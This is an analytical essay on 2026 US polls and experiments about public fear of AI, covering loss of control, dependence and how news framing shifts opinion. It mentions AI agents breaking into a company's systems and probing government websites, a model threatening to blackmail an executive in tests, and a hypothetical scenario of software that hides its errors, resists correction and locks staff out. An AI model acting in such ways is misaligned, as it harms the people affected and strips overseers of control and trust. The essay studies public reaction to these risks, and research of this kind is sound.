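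On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Early in September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement.

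These events happened within about eleven weeks, so a poll in late September could reflect any of them. They also came during the campaign for the November midterms, when candidates were arguing about AI and many communities were fighting plans for data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", so Americans' answers to pollsters could partly reflect their opinion of him.

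### Did more people come to fear losing control?

After the incidents, roughly the same share of registered US voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind as in August 2025, almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face. The share was 62 per cent in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, described in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The poll covered 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, and is the closest test of whether the incidents frightened people who had not worried before.

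Opinion among registered voters, the group that Reuters compared, hardly changed between August 2025 and October 2026. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* gives the August 2025 figure as 58%, four points below the 62% for October 2026. But the 58% refers to all adults and the 62% to registered voters, so the difference is not evidence of a rise.

The fear was also already common in May 2023, when 61% of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The polls were worded differently, so their figures do not form a precise trend, and the 2023 poll followed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But about six in ten Americans seem to have held this fear since soon after ChatGPT appeared. Many of those who heard about the attack on Hugging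 Face already thought AI could get out of control, and would have given the same answer before and after.

Opinion did clearly change on another question in the same Reuters/Ipsos polls. Reuters reported that 57% of voters in October 2026 opposed letting the government use AI to choose what the armed forces strike, up from 49% in August 2025. With samples this large, an eight-point change is well beyond what chance would explain. This question is about delegating a decision rather than about machines escaping. The attack, in which agents broke into the wrong company's computers, could have made voters less willing to trust software to pick targets. However, the two polls were fourteen months apart, and Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, which worded the question differently, had already found 51% of adults opposed. Opposition may well have started to grow before July.

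Reuters and Ipsos also repeated a broader question over a shorter period. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times reported that this was up from 36% in August and the highest level since the question was first asked in March. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between the two would be about four points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the three-point rise could easily be chance. The August poll was also taken after the attack, so this comparison could only show the effect of the resignation and the calls for a slowdown.

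### What was already changing before July

Americans were already growing more negative about AI before the attack by OpenAI's agents. In March, Quinnipiac University reported that a growing number of people thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. An NBC survey of registered voters, taken before the attack, found that 46% had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones, according to Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*.

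Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports one of the larger changes, a rise in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The article doesn't give the 2026 interview dates, so the rise may have come before or after July. The share had also been 40% in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, so overall opinion had returned to about where it stood then. Only adults aged 18 to 29 were clearly more negative than in 2023, with the share rising from 30% to 47% in 2026.

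People in Gallup's survey grew more worried about AI even as their opinion of its abilities improved for several tasks. The share who said AI was worse than humans at driving, giving financial advice or giving medical advice was five to seven points lower than in 2023. The share barely changed for hiring recommendations.

The two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center make a good baseline because they questioned mostly the same people, and nearly all the interviews took place before the public could have known about the attack. The first ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026. The second ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Between the two surveys, the share of people expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change that could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9%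 to 60.6%.

That increase of almost twelve points is larger than any that Reuters or Gallup reported for voters or adults as a whole, and it can be explained without a runaway AI. Data centres are noisy and use a great deal of electricity, and people may blame them for higher bills. A comparison of answers about data centres from February and September could easily have made the attack look responsible for a change that had mostly happened before it.

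| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind (voters) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | Reuters |
| Government should not use AI to determine strike targets (voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | Reuters |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | The Straits Times |
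| AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | Gallup |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Fear of job losses is another likely cause of the growing hostility, and it can turn people against AI even if they haven't heard about a hacking incident. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household* (2026) reported that in early June, 53% feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. By October, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said the same of illegal immigration. CBS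 News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Age and party made less difference.

### What the incidents may still have changed

The polls therefore give little support to the claim that the incidents made many more Americans fear losing control of AI, but they don't rule out an effect. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI *could* risk the future of humankind, and a person who thought this faintly possible in 2025 and likely in 2026 would agree both times. A question about how likely people think it is, or how soon they expect it, might have shown a change.

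Overall totals can also stay stable while people change their minds in opposite directions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared each person's two answers about AI's expected impact on the country and found a correlation of 0.64. It would have been 1 if everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people therefore gave a noticeably different answer within a few months, although the national figures barely changed. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have had no firm opinion and answered differently on the day.

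Party loyalty could have had a similar effect in the autumn. Democrats may have become more worried as prominent researchers gave warnings, while some Republicans may have followed Trump in dismissing those warnings. In the Rutgers series, confidence in AI had already moved in opposite directions in the two parties. Reuters gave only an overall figure for how many people feared AI getting out of control, so its report cannot show whether the parties diverged.

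In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Even comparing people who had followed the news with people who had not would give only weak evidence that the news changed opinion, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

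The calls for a slowdown may have influenced people's views on remedies more than their fear of the danger. Most leaders of AI companies opposed a slowdown before September, but afterwards several of them agreed with the people who wanted one. In August 2025, though, 68% of adults already wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In October 2026, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation. The questions are too different to show whether support rose.

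The public was cautious about AI, but very few people in the CBS News survey wanted to stop its development completely, and most thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries. Some people must have wanted both safety and a lead over China, and they might have answered differently if a pollster had asked how far behind China they would let the United States fall.

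### Escaping machines or slow dependence

Most of these polls would be a poor guide to fears about dependence even if they had shown a clear reaction to the incidents. The CBS survey asked whether AI models would "act on their own to harm people", which describes a machine escaping human control. Most respondents worried about that, and even more worried that other people would use AI to cause harm. Neither possibility describes the benefits office, where the software had no goals of its own and the managers meant no harm.

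Questions about "control" are more ambiguous. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That goal is easy to agree with, and almost as many people said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could have taken "human control" to mean shutting down rogue agents, keeping a doctor involved in a diagnosis, or making companies obey the law.

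Two people interviewed for *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, worry about different things. A truck driver from Minnesota brings up *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main worry is losing his job. A woman from New Mexico is not bothered by how fast AI is developing, but she expects people to overuse it and become lazy because they no longer have to research things for themselves. Her worry is much closer to dependence than his, yet her answer to a question about speed would place her among the people less concerned about AI.

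The August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll included a question that could cover both fears. Sixty-seven per cent of adults agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, while 58 per cent thought it could risk the future of humankind. Some people therefore expected a loss of control that would stop short of catastrophe. They might have been thinking of AI making decisions in benefits offices across a country, or of an economy without enough jobs. Repeating that question would be more useful than asking about extinction again, particularly if people could explain what they thought would get out of control.

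In an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people "losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People worried more about AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) and eliminating many jobs (65%), and less about economic inequality (54%).

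In the same season as the warnings about extinction, almost twice as many people saw a high risk of slow dependence on AI as saw a high risk of human extinction. The worry about dependence was more common among people under 50 (67%) than among adults as a whole, and majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (63%) and Republicans (55%) shared it. The gap between the parties was about as wide as it was on extinction, but only a quarter of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A politician looking for a concern about AI that voters in both parties share might do better to talk about people losing their judgement than about extinction.

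Respondents were prompted, so the result does not show that people would bring up dependence themselves. The question is also about people in general, so someone thinking of teenagers who ask a chatbot what to say to their friends could give the same answer as someone thinking of a ministry that depends on AI. There is no earlier reading to compare, so nobody can tell whether the events of the summer affected the result. A year earlier, about half of Americans told Pew they were highly concerned about losing the ability to do things for themselves, but the wording alone could explain the difference between the two results.

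By coincidence, 62% is also the share of voters who said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk. A headline could summarise either result as "six in ten fear losing control to AI", but the Reuters/Ipsos result concerns machines that people cannot stop, while the earlier one concerns people who can no longer make decisions without machines.

The failures of public decisions come closer to the second fear, dependence, than anything that happened in July 2026, but pollsters barely measured how opinion changed after them. An attack by AI agents gives pollsters an obvious reason to ask about AI escaping human control. A long breakdown of a widely used AI service would be a better occasion to ask about dependence, because hospitals, councils and benefits offices would have to find out which of their staff could still do the work.

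## What experiments show about changing people's minds

Several teams have tested the effects of texts about AI or robots by choosing at random who reads them. This method can isolate the effect of a text, which the polls of autumn 2026 could not do for any one event. Most of the texts are about machines that escape control, treat people unfairly or take their jobs, so the results apply only partly to slow dependence.

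### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of catastrophic AI risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Besides *Nature*'s editors, its supporters include Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who said in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats takes the focus away from things that matter now. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of extinction brings the industry gains such as investment and influence over policy, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

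Swoboda and colleagues question both steps. Extra investment, for instance, could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. Their version of the argument is almost entirely about companies, executives and politicians, and they mention ordinary readers only as people whose attention might run out.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI distracts people from its present harms. Their 2025 paper in *PNAS*, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried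 about catastrophe and about present harms.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. If the headlines had greatly distracted people from present harms, the effect would almost certainly have shown up with so many participants. Becoming more worried about one danger from AI evidently does not make people less worried about another, at least within a single survey.

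Institutions have limited money and time. A reader can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which witnesses to call, and a foundation that moves a grant from work on discrimination to work on extinction takes funding away from people. Both could happen without any change in public concern about discrimination. To test this part of the hypothesis, researchers would have to examine how committees, regulators and funders spent their time and money as the warnings became prominent, and estimate what they would have done otherwise. Newspapers also have limited space. Participants who read a headline about catastrophe could still think of harms they had read about elsewhere, but readers cannot recall a story that an editor dropped to make room.

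Hoes and Gilardi contrasted catastrophe with harms that people already recognise. Gradual dependence on AI is vaguer than those harms, so stories about hostile machines might distract people from it more easily. A reader who has just been told that losing control means a robot uprising may find it harder to see that a benefits office has lost control of its decisions.

### Software that "thinks"

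Critics of AI coverage also object to language that makes software sound like a person, as Johnson and Verdicchio did with the word "autonomy". In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues review the literature and argue that descriptions of AI systems influence how people understand them and which roles people let them fill. Their example is the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", which presents the software as a speaker and may lead people to expect other human qualities from it. If they are right, the journalists who called Albania's virtual minister "she" may have made it seem more natural to let software award contracts.

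In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After excluding those who did badly in a reading quiz, they had 815 participants. Each answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages drawn from three published articles.

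Hou and colleagues gave 718 of their participants neutral articles explaining either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and purchases. They wrote a humanlike and a plainer version of each set. In the humanlike version, they wrote that "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", and in the plainer one that "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". Both versions gave the same facts, but the humanlike one described the AI as acting by itself, while the plainer one described it as a tool that people used.

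Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to judge whether the two versions had different effects. A Bayes factor is the probability of the answers if the wording had an effect, divided by their probability if it had none. A factor of 10 means the answers are ten times as probable if there was an effect. Hou and colleagues treat factors between one third and three as inconclusive.

The evidence favoured no difference between the humanlike and the plainer wording on 12 of 13 measures, and was inconclusive on the other. People's answers about their fear of losing control were about seven times as probable if the wording had made no difference as if it had made one. So were their answers about how much responsibility the AI itself bore when it contributed to some harm, such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies. This counts against the idea that a humanlike verb is enough to make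 readers blame the machine and forget the people who deployed it.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues does not rule out a slower effect, and they accept that repeated exposure might matter. Nearly nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot, and one set of articles was unlikely to undo the impression left by years of films, advertising and conversation. The experiment also tested explanations of how a technology works, not reports about giving it authority. When a headline calls a program a minister, the difference is more than a choice of verb, because readers also learn that the program now holds an office.

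### Ninety-seven readers of alarming articles

The other 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether any text could change opinions in one sitting. The articles were extracts from a paper on AI systems that go "rogue", a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

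After people read the alarming articles, their average view of AI's effect on society worsened by 0.40 points on a five-step scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. People who read the neutral articles became slightly more positive on both measures, so the alarming articles left their readers about half a point more negative by comparison.

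The same readers hardly changed their minds about how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm. This does not support critics who fear that stories about dangerous machines let companies escape blame, although the evidence on the AI's own share of responsibility was inconclusive.

The alarming articles were largely about AI that escapes human control, yet the evidence on whether they changed people's fear of losing control was inconclusive (Bayes factor 0.68). People may have expressed this fear so strongly before reading that their scores had little room to rise. Their average before reading was 3.21, which is slightly stronger than "agree" if the five answers were scored from 0 to 4. If they were scored from 1 to 5, that average is only just above neutral, and there was plenty of room for a rise.

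High starting agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after participants read the material. The earlier questions were mostly about influence and dependence: whether AI can influence people's opinions, whether people may rely on it too much for important decisions, and whether it may become harder to override. The later ones were mostly about AI escaping human control: whether it may act in ways that nobody fully understands, whether it may become harmful and uncontrollable, and whether people may be unable to turn it off.

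| What people read | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plainer wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, including the one that read a neutral explanation of film recommendations. That explanation is unlikely to have made people much less afraid of AI. The later statements were probably harder to agree with. After reading, people still had room on the scale to express more fear, so the top of the scale did not limit their answers.

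Comparing the groups after reading is a better test, because they all started from nearly the same average and answered the same questions. Readers of the alarming articles finished between 0.19 and 0.63 points higher than the other groups. This suggests that the articles made people more afraid of uncontrollable AI than they would otherwise have been, and that the test of change within the group did not detect it. The gap was smallest between these readers and the people who had read about language models. One of the articles about language models explained that nobody knows exactly how such models work, which is close to one of the statements participants were asked about afterwards.

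The comparison is still rough because the quiz removed 3 of the 100 people who read the alarming articles but 38 of the 200 who read the plainer account of language models. The remaining groups may therefore differ in how carefully they read.

The fall in agreement may also mean that Americans find it easier to believe that people will rely too much on AI than that people will be unable to switch it off. The ABC News poll of October 2026 found a similar gap. But one statement, that AI can influence opinions, may have raised the first average by itself, because hardly anyone would dispute it.

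In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for the public to take threats to humanity more seriously, tested such warnings by showing news articles and videos about AI to people in the Netherlands and the United States. It asked them before and after what might cause human extinction, and more people named AI the second time. Far fewer people had heard the argument then, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Participants may also have repeated what they had just read or watched without believing it. Hou and colleagues' question about AI's effect on society is a stricter test, because the articles in that study did not supply the answer.

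### Robots on the factory floor

A German experiment included a text about people losing a say in their own work. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, questioned 1,151 people recruited to match the German working population in age and gender. Each participant read one of six invented newspaper articles, each a few sentences long, about robots that work alongside people in factories. The articles covered jobs, safety and autonomy, with one positive and one negative article on each subject.

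In the negative article on autonomy, rigidly programmed robots interfere with workers' decisions, control how fast they work and monitor them too closely, until workers risk becoming interchangeable. In the positive version, robots take over dull tasks and workers gain freedom. The negative article is more about subordination than dependence, because the workers still know how to do the job but have lost control over how they do it.

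Participants noticed the articles' slant and found the negative ones far more frightening. Their general opinions of such robots differed much less. On scales from 0 to 100, people who read a positive article rated the robots' safety at 61.4 on average, and people who read a negative one rated it at 55.8. The averages were 64.8 and 62.8 for benefits, and 60.0 and 56.8 for overall value.

The gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations for safety, 0.1 for benefits and 0.2 for value. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Most researchers would call these gaps small, but they are notable given that the article takes less than a minute to read.

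Whether the article was about jobs, safety or autonomy made little difference to how beneficial or valuable people thought the robots were. Germans may still care more about some of these issues than others. Brauner and colleagues asked whether robots are safe and useful, but not whether workers would keep a say in their own work, so they could have missed any fear of losing autonomy that an article caused.

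Brauner and colleagues also conclude that, after negative articles, risk tends to become a "dealbreaker" that benefits cannot offset. Their own figures make this doubtful. Higher "perceived risks" scores appear to mean that people felt safer, which fits a table in the paper linking higher scores to a better overall opinion of robots. If so, the figures suggest that benefits counted for more among people who felt unsafe than among those who felt safe, which would be nearly the opposite of a dealbreaker.

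### Bringing a distant risk closer

People may find it hard to worry about slowly becoming dependent on AI because the worst effects are years away and seem to happen to institutions. Two recent studies tested whether a personal story can overcome this kind of distance. The studies were about science funding, satellites and the climate, and used AI only to help write the stories, so they are indirect evidence of how people respond to AI risk.

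In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues asked Americans to write a story about their own lives in a possible future. A program collected details about each participant, wrote an opening, and suggested a few words whenever the participant paused. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, with 894, an attack on satellites disrupted an ordinary day.

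Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same subject. Others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Ashkinaze and colleagues then measured how close the risk felt and how strongly people supported policies against it. The table shows the personal story's advantage in standard deviations.

| Personal story compared with | Closeness, science funding | Support, science funding | Closeness, satellites | Support, satellites |
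|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they increased support for protecting satellites and hardly changed support for science funding. If opinions follow a bell curve, the advantage of 0.54 for protecting satellites puts the average story-writer above about 71% of the people who read the ready-made story, compared with only about 56% for the advantage of 0.16 for science funding.

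Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people's opinions on science funding were already more settled than their opinions on satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject became 0.32 standard deviations more supportive than similar people who had read the ready-made story, while those who knew more did not change. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed the policy questions between the two experiments, and they did not randomly assign how settled people's opinions were.

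The satellite stories are the closest parallel to dependence on AI. In about a third of the useful comments on what had worked well, participants described dependencies or weaknesses they had not noticed before, often their reliance on card and phone payments. One wrote that "a lot of what I use works on these systems". They noticed this by imagining that the systems had suddenly stopped. A writer who wants people to recognise slow dependence on AI might do best to have the software stop working in the story, as Forster did with his Machine.

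However, personal stories can also distract people from the policy. In the science experiment, about one in eight of the useful complaints came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. The same could happen with the benefits office. A participant who imagined waiting for her own payment might become angry about delays but not wonder whether any caseworker could decide a claim without the software.

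Some participants also refused to believe the details. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for liking the science story and for disliking it. A scenario that unfolds slowly has to include specific numbers, such as how many years pass and how many staff are lost, and sceptical readers can reject any of them.

The other study, on climate change, found even less effect on what people were willing to support. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave American parents two descriptions of 2050, one after little climate action and one after a great deal. Some parents read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of either an unnamed person living in 2050 or their own child as an adult. For the letters from the child, the researchers had asked parents for the child's name, age and location.

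Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies (the differences from the report were −0.01 and −0.05 points). Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Donations were three or four percentage points more common after the letters, but this could easily be chance. A letter from the reader's own child worked no better than one from a stranger. Both kinds made a good outcome seem less likely to parents.

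Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the parents who opened both pictures of the future, as they had planned. This left 1,654 parents, with 659 in the group that read the report but only 515 and 480 in the groups that read letters. If impatient or sceptical parents were more likely to give up on the letters, those who remained were no longer a random selection, and the comparison with the report may be biased in either direction.

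Most Americans have had years to form an opinion on climate policy, so the failure of the letters fits the idea that stories change unsettled opinions most. Opinions on dependence on AI may be less settled, like those on satellites. Many people have a view on AI in general, but probably few have decided whether a government department should pay for staff who can work without it. That leaves more room for persuasion, including by people who argue that such staff are a waste of money.

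### Comparing the slow story with the sudden one

None of these experiments gave some people a story about slow dependence and others a story about sudden takeover. Hou and colleagues' alarming articles were largely about sudden takeover, and the German article on autonomy only touched on slow dependence. Comparing results across the two experiments would not help, because they used different texts and questions in different countries.

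Nor would it be enough to write one story of each kind. The usual versions differ in speed, in whether the AI is hostile and in whether people die. If the takeover frightened readers more, nobody could tell which of these differences was responsible. An experimenter could separate the first two by writing four stories with the same ending, in which a government can no longer take benefit decisions back from its software:

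| | The software has no aims of its own | The software resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Over fifteen years | Staff retire, and nobody trains their successors | It hides more of its errors each year, and staff stop looking for them |
| In one week | A faulty update wipes out the only usable copy of the rules | It locks the staff out |

Two more groups would each read one article, either a neutral one about the same software or one about something else. The neutral article matters because merely reading about AI may affect the answers. Several writers should produce versions of each story, equal in length and about equally vivid. Otherwise, differences in the answers might only reflect one writer's skill at frightening readers.

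The first question afterwards should ask people to explain in their own words how a country could lose control of its decisions, because any prompted question would give them ideas. Every group would then answer the same separate questions about dependence and about escaping machines, in random order. Using the same questions would avoid the problem with Hou and colleagues' two sets of statements. It would also extend the test of the distraction hypothesis. If people who read about hostile software worried less about dependence than people who read the neutral article, fear of hostile software would have crowded out fear of dependence.

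The letters about the climate show why the experiment would also need to measure what people are prepared to do. Participants could say how many extra weeks they would wait for a benefit decision to keep some caseworkers in practice, or divide a fixed budget between a secure off-switch and staff training. A good story about slow dependence should lead them to put more money into training, and one about software that locks people out should lead them to put more into the switch. If both stories only made people want more of everything, they would have raised alarm without conveying what the danger was.

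Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the effects of two of the stories differ by 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as the difference between the personal story and the ready-made one in their effects on support for science funding. Each group would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² participants, or about 700, to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. Six groups would require about 4,200 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. A group of 97, the number who read Hou and colleagues' alarming articles, would be far too small.

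The experimenter should question the same people again a month later. The effect of the alarming stories might have faded by then, as the effect of one-off texts often does. The effect of the slow stories could also fade, or it could grow, because most participants would since have dealt with a bank, school or council that uses such software, and might have asked someone there what happens when the software is wrong.
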